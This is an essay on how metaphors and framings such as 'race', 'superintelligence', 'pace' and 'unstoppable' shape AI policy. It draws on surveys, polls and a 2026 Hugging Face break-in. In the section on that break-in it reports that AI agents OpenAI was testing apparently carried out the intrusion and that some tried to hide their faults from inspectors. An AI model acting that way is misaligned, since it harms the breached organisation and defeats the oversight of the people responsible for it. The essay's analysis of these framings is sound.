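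Schön was mainly interested in social policy, where he thought the difficulties had "more to do with problem setting than with problem solving", as quoted in UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making*. Planners who called a slum a "blight" were treating it as a disease, and clearance then looked like surgery. Although the department store in *Berman v. Parker* (1954) was in decent condition, the US Supreme Court let the city of Washington take it because it stood in a blighted district. Justice Douglas accepted the planners' view that they had to redevelop the whole area, much as a surgeon removes healthy tissue around a tumour, or it might become a slum again, "as though possessed of a congenital disease".

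Other people saw the same kind of neighbourhood as a natural community. The psychologist Marc Fried interviewed people whom Boston had moved out of its West End and found that many of them grieved for it. Planners had counted missing bathrooms, while Fried asked about friends and relatives. Schön and Martin Rein argued in *Frame Reflection* (1994) that some disputes never end because each party's frame determines which facts it considers relevant, so more of one side's facts won't persuade the other. They suggested that the parties examine their own frames and try to see the problem as their opponents do.

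The word "blight" may have had less influence than Schön thought. The Housing Act of 1949 gave American cities federal money for clearing slums, and developers wanted the land. Some officials probably chose the word to justify a decision they had already made. The paintbrush is a better example of a metaphor that changed what people did, because the researchers had already tried other ideas. They could also test the new idea by painting something, whereas nobody could test the comparison between a slum and a disease until the residents had gone.

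### The race

Describing AI development as a race implies that there is a finish line, that only one competitor can win, and that time spent on safety tests is lost. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could discourage caution and cooperation even if nobody was racing, and could help start a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the warning and adds that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions less likely.

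A real race would have this effect whatever people called it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each have some capability $c$ and choose a level of caution $s$ between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, and its AI then avoids disaster with probability $s$. Team 1 beats team 2 when

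$c_1 - s_1 > c_2 - s_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s_1 - s_2 < c_1 - c_2$

A team that leads by 0.3 can be up to 0.3 more cautious than its rival and still win. Two equal teams that care only about winning will both abandon all caution. In this model, talk of a race is dangerous when it makes a team overestimate how close its rival is or how bad coming second would be.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that much of the race between the United States and China is imaginary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the story began as "a fiction", that people promote its stronger forms almost exclusively in the West, and that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach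 superintelligence first. But Chinese writers also use the language of competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in *People's Daily*.

Gao's phrase implies rivalry but not a finish line. Countries can compete in steelmaking or medicine for a century without any of them winning permanently. The argument for cutting safety tests depends on two conditions that ordinary competition lacks: a rival heading for the same goal, and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. American AI companies probably come closer to meeting the first condition than the two governments do, and nobody yet knows whether the second holds.

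The AI race story is useful to people in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer reports that some of the story's supporters are sincerely concerned and that others want government contracts, looser regulation or a return on their investments.

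In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several arguments about an AI arms race on 2,000 Americans, and published the results the next year in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told everyone that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Each participant then read either a nationalist argument for staying ahead, an argument about the risk of war, an appeal to common humanity, or nothing further. All of them rated two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

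The arguments did little to change people's preferences. Many participants supported both policies, although a military build-up could make cooperation harder. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain this trade-off. The experiment can't show what effect the word "race" had, because every participant had read about an arms race. Testing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning would require another group that read about the same investments without mention of a race.

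Newer experiments of that kind are hard to find, and the recent evidence comes mostly from polls. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, with Republicans (54%) more likely to say so than Democrats (34%). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who know AI better care more about American leadership. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These polls suggest that the race frame has not closed the debate for most voters, though it may well have more influence on officials.

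### New names for institutes and for AI

According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal in 1955, largely to distinguish his summer workshop from cybernetics, the dominant approach at the time. Sinha thinks the name has distorted policy ever since by inviting people to compare computation with human thought. That is difficult to test, because we can't observe how policy would have developed under a different name.

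Recent name changes are easier to study, because we can compare an organisation's remit before and after. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. But in the same announcement, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and which many people would call safety work.

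The name fits the narrower remit but probably didn't cause it. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but like its British counterpart, it kept testing models for cyber and biological risks. Someone who judged by the names alone would overestimate how much either institute had changed.

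President Trump's new word is more ambitious. At the United Nations in September 2026, as Sinha reports, he urged people to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and declared that whoever wins it "wins". Three policies soon carried the new name:

- On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.
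- The United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

These institutions are new, but the word didn't determine what they do. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune in September 2026, so the two governments agreed to meet without settling on a shared name for the talks.

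The word "superintelligence" could still confuse a later debate. Many researchers think superintelligence, as they use the word, should have special rules or should not exist. If officials use the same word for chatbots already on sale, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound like a proposal to ban ChatGPT.

### From "pause" to "pace"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, and it eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of their companies paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

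In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators, that OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same, and that Musk had posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Axios reported that Trump rejected guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

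"Pace" is an attractive word for a company because it doesn't reject the race. Runners lose ground when they pause, but they pace themselves to finish well, so a chief executive who wants to pace the frontier can still intend to win. This could explain why Altman supported the essay and not the letter, but so could at least three other differences.

First, the proposals differed largely in what they requested, so the contrast between them is emphasis framing at most. The letter specified a threshold and a minimum number of months, so anyone could check whether a laboratory had complied. Amodei asked for specific evaluators but didn't ask everyone to stop, which would have burdened the companies much more.

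Events had also changed the debate before the wording changed. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. In August, nearly a month before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI used the word "pause" again in September, when it stopped most work on its most capable models after another incident. The company was evidently willing to use the word once it had a specific reason to stop. Sinha counts roughly one wave of public concern about AI safety a year since the 2023 letter, and attributes the latest to the break-in and to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone.

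Finally, supporting an appeal requires little commitment. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which went on to train several large models. His support for "pace" is therefore weak evidence of what his company will do. The best evidence that the new word matters would be companies accepting limits called "pacing" that they had recently refused under another name, when nothing else had changed, but so far nobody has found such a case.

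### Three ways to describe the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI says it found four days later that agents it was testing had probably carried it out.

People have described these events in at least three ways, and each description suggests a different remedy.

| Description | Who or what is at fault | Remedy it suggests | What people may overlook |
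|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents escaped | The AI systems | Stronger containment, monitoring and ways to shut agents down | Who built the agents and approved the test |
| A company's product was faulty | OpenAI | Legal liability, inspections and safety rules | Agents that look for ways around the safeguards |
| The industry gained publicity | Companies and credulous journalists | Scepticism, and checks on what companies tell investors | The harm to Hugging Face |

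The anthropologist Nat Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), he complains that policymakers talked about the agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*. He thinks this leads to "small-ball solutions", such as keeping the agents out or punishing them, when lawmakers should examine the companies. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that describing AI in human terms in policy can blur the responsibility of the people who design and deploy a system.

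The law about dangerous animals suggests that the problem is less serious than they fear. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls someone, English and American courts will generally hold the owner liable, even if the owner was careful. The tiger acted on its own, but nobody thinks this excuses the owner. Similarly, headlines called the agents "rogue", but Senator Josh Hawley still opened an investigation of OpenAI, as Axios reported in September 2026. Hou and colleagues also found that human-like verbs had no clear effect on whom readers held responsible.

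Calling the agents a faulty product focuses attention on OpenAI, which seems right because it chose to run the test. But the agents were not on sale, so product-safety rules like those in the EU's AI Act would not have covered this incident. Some of the agents also looked for a way to hide their faults from inspectors, which a faulty brake doesn't do. The people who warn of rogue agents are right that testing such a system requires more care than testing a brake.

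An opinion column in Mint treats the affair as useful publicity. It argues that AI companies are preparing huge public listings, that stories of dangerous AI advertise the technology's power, and that companies which admit to risks look responsible enough to police themselves. It compares letting them do so to letting arsonists be firefighters. Companies benefit from seeming powerful, and investors have reason to remember this when they read a warning.

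The column is much weaker as an account of what happened. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, and it had no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI. The column says that the people shaping the story don't blame any specific company, but the headline it quotes at the start names OpenAI. It also claims that nobody writes about the lethal potential of atomic energy, which is false. And a story can be true even if a company profits from it.

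A person can accept parts of all three descriptions. The agents chose their methods, OpenAI was responsible for them, and the publicity may have helped the industry. The descriptions conflict mainly when someone treats one remedy as sufficient.

### Does calling AI unstoppable weaken support for rules?

Kendall-Taylor also says that people who want regulation often undermine it by making AI sound unstoppable. He quotes two American senators. Ruben Gallego said that Congress "cannot match the speed of it", and Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream. Voters who think nothing can stop AI may see no point in trying. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that talk of inevitability also suits companies that would rather not have rules. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026)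 advises campaigners to avoid opening with stories of an unstoppable force and to show that people design and control AI.

The idea is plausible, but the institute's published evidence doesn't test it directly. Its early interviews support the claim that some people think this way. For *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues interviewed 25 Americans for two hours each. Some thought AI would almost inevitably replace human activities, while others saw this as something to avoid.

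The main research, which FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) summarises, includes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants read one of 32 short messages or no message at all, then answered questions about AI. None of the messages called AI unstoppable. The questions covered support for regulation, but the survey results that the FrameWorks Institute presents concern other beliefs:

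- Two messages about the people behind AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6% compared with the group that read nothing.
- A message that said AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by under 2%, which was not a significant change. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, the increase was 6.5%.

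The result for the echo suggests that the added claim about power mattered more than the metaphor. This fits the other evidence that a message's content usually has more effect than its wording. The comparison group read nothing, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a particular framing from the effect of simply reading about AI.

There is also a risk that some of the results are due to chance. If the researchers compared all 32 messages with the control group on each of their five sets of questions, then even if no message had any effect, the usual 5% threshold would produce about

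$32 \times 5 \times 0.05 = 8$

significant results. The institute mentions no correction for this. The surveys also took place between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was at most four months old, so people who have since used chatbots every day might respond differently.

Research on frightening health messages partly supports Kendall-Taylor. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's meta-analysis (2000) found that strong warnings worked best when they also told people something effective they could do. A warning that leaves this out can lead people to dismiss the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) reviewed a larger set of experiments and agreed that practical advice helps, but they found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Most of these studies concerned personal choices such as smoking, so they are only a rough guide to opinions about laws.

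Calling AI unstoppable could raise or lower support for regulation. Suppose a voter values a law at the harm she expects multiplied by the share of it she thinks the law would prevent. Before the message, she expects 50 units of harm and thinks the law would prevent half, so the law is worth 25 to her. If the message raises her estimate of the harm to 80 but lowers the share to a fifth, the law is worth only 16. If the share falls only to two-fifths, the law is worth 32, so her support rises. To find out which effect is more common, an experiment would have to measure both how much harm people expect and how much of it they think the law would prevent.

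Polls show that pessimism and support for regulation can coexist. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found Americans broadly pessimistic about AI, and majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 59% of voters thought AI was moving too fast and only 36% were confident the government could regulate it properly. Low confidence might weaken support for a particular law, as Kendall-Taylor fears, but many people with little confidence in the government still want it to act. Gallego's remark can also mean that Congress should create an agency that works faster than Congress.

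### Is AI merely a product?

"AI is not good or evil. It's a product," Kendall-Taylor writes in his article. Yet his own institute lists "AI as a consumer product" among the ways of thinking that hinder campaigners, because people who think of AI as something to buy worry about who can afford it and overlook its use by police forces and hospitals. The two positions are compatible if he means something whose maker is answerable for it and the institute means something people buy in a shop. Readers can't be expected to know which meaning he intends.

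The FrameWorks Institute's research shows more clearly how its framing can close a debate. The institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then add that it isn't conscious the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI could take over, and the institute counts it as a success that the conversation moved away from "unrealized dystopian concerns". That leaves more room to discuss biased data in policing and child welfare, as the institute intended.

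But the reassurance rests on a fact that has little to do with the danger, since an AI agent doesn't need to be conscious to break into a computer. The definition fits software that scores loan applicants much better than it fits an agent that runs commands on a network. The institute admits that the definition leaves out technical detail, but here it leaves out the property that matters, which is the agent's ability to act without a person deciding each step. A voter who learned about AI from this message might conclude that people are always in control of it, even though the agents at Hugging Face had acted for days before OpenAI identified them as its own. The message misclassifies the agent in the same sense as before, because "people decide everything it does" is true of the loan software but not of the agent.

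Campaigners could avoid the problem by saying that companies are responsible for AI systems and that these systems can still act in ways the companies didn't intend. This is true, and it gives a reason for regulation without making AI sound unstoppable.

### Checks for readers

A reader who meets a striking comparison can start by trying several others. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) lists 49 common frames, drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies, which could help someone who can't think of an alternative. AI development is like a race, but it is also like the aircraft industry, where Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely but a crash damages trust in both. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, and rivals learn from each other's accidents. People who think of aircraft will ask who investigates AI incidents and who sees the reports, and these questions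 are useful even if AI doesn't resemble an aircraft.

Readers should also write down how the two things being compared differ. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials to make separate lists of the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present one. An important example was the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government decided to vaccinate everyone after a soldier died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to cases of a rare paralysing illness. A list of differences would have included that nobody had found the virus spreading outside one army base. Any two things differ in countless ways, so the list is most useful if it records why each difference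 matters.

The last check is to ask what would follow if the comparison were false. In 1976 some experts wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. This would have delayed vaccination somewhat if the comparison with 1918 was right, but spared people needless side effects if it was wrong. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found some evidence that this kind of question helps. Students judged research on the death penalty more fairly when asked to imagine that a study had produced the opposite result, whereas telling them to be fair and unbiased had little effect. Nobody seems to have tested the method on comparisons for AI.

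Asking this question about the race with China separates policies that people often defend together. Protecting a model's weights from thieves is worthwhile even if China isn't racing, because criminals could steal them too. Testing agents in better-isolated systems is worthwhile either way. Skipping a month of safety tests to stay ahead makes sense only if a rival is less than a month behind, coming first brings a lasting advantage, and that advantage is worth the added risk of an accident.
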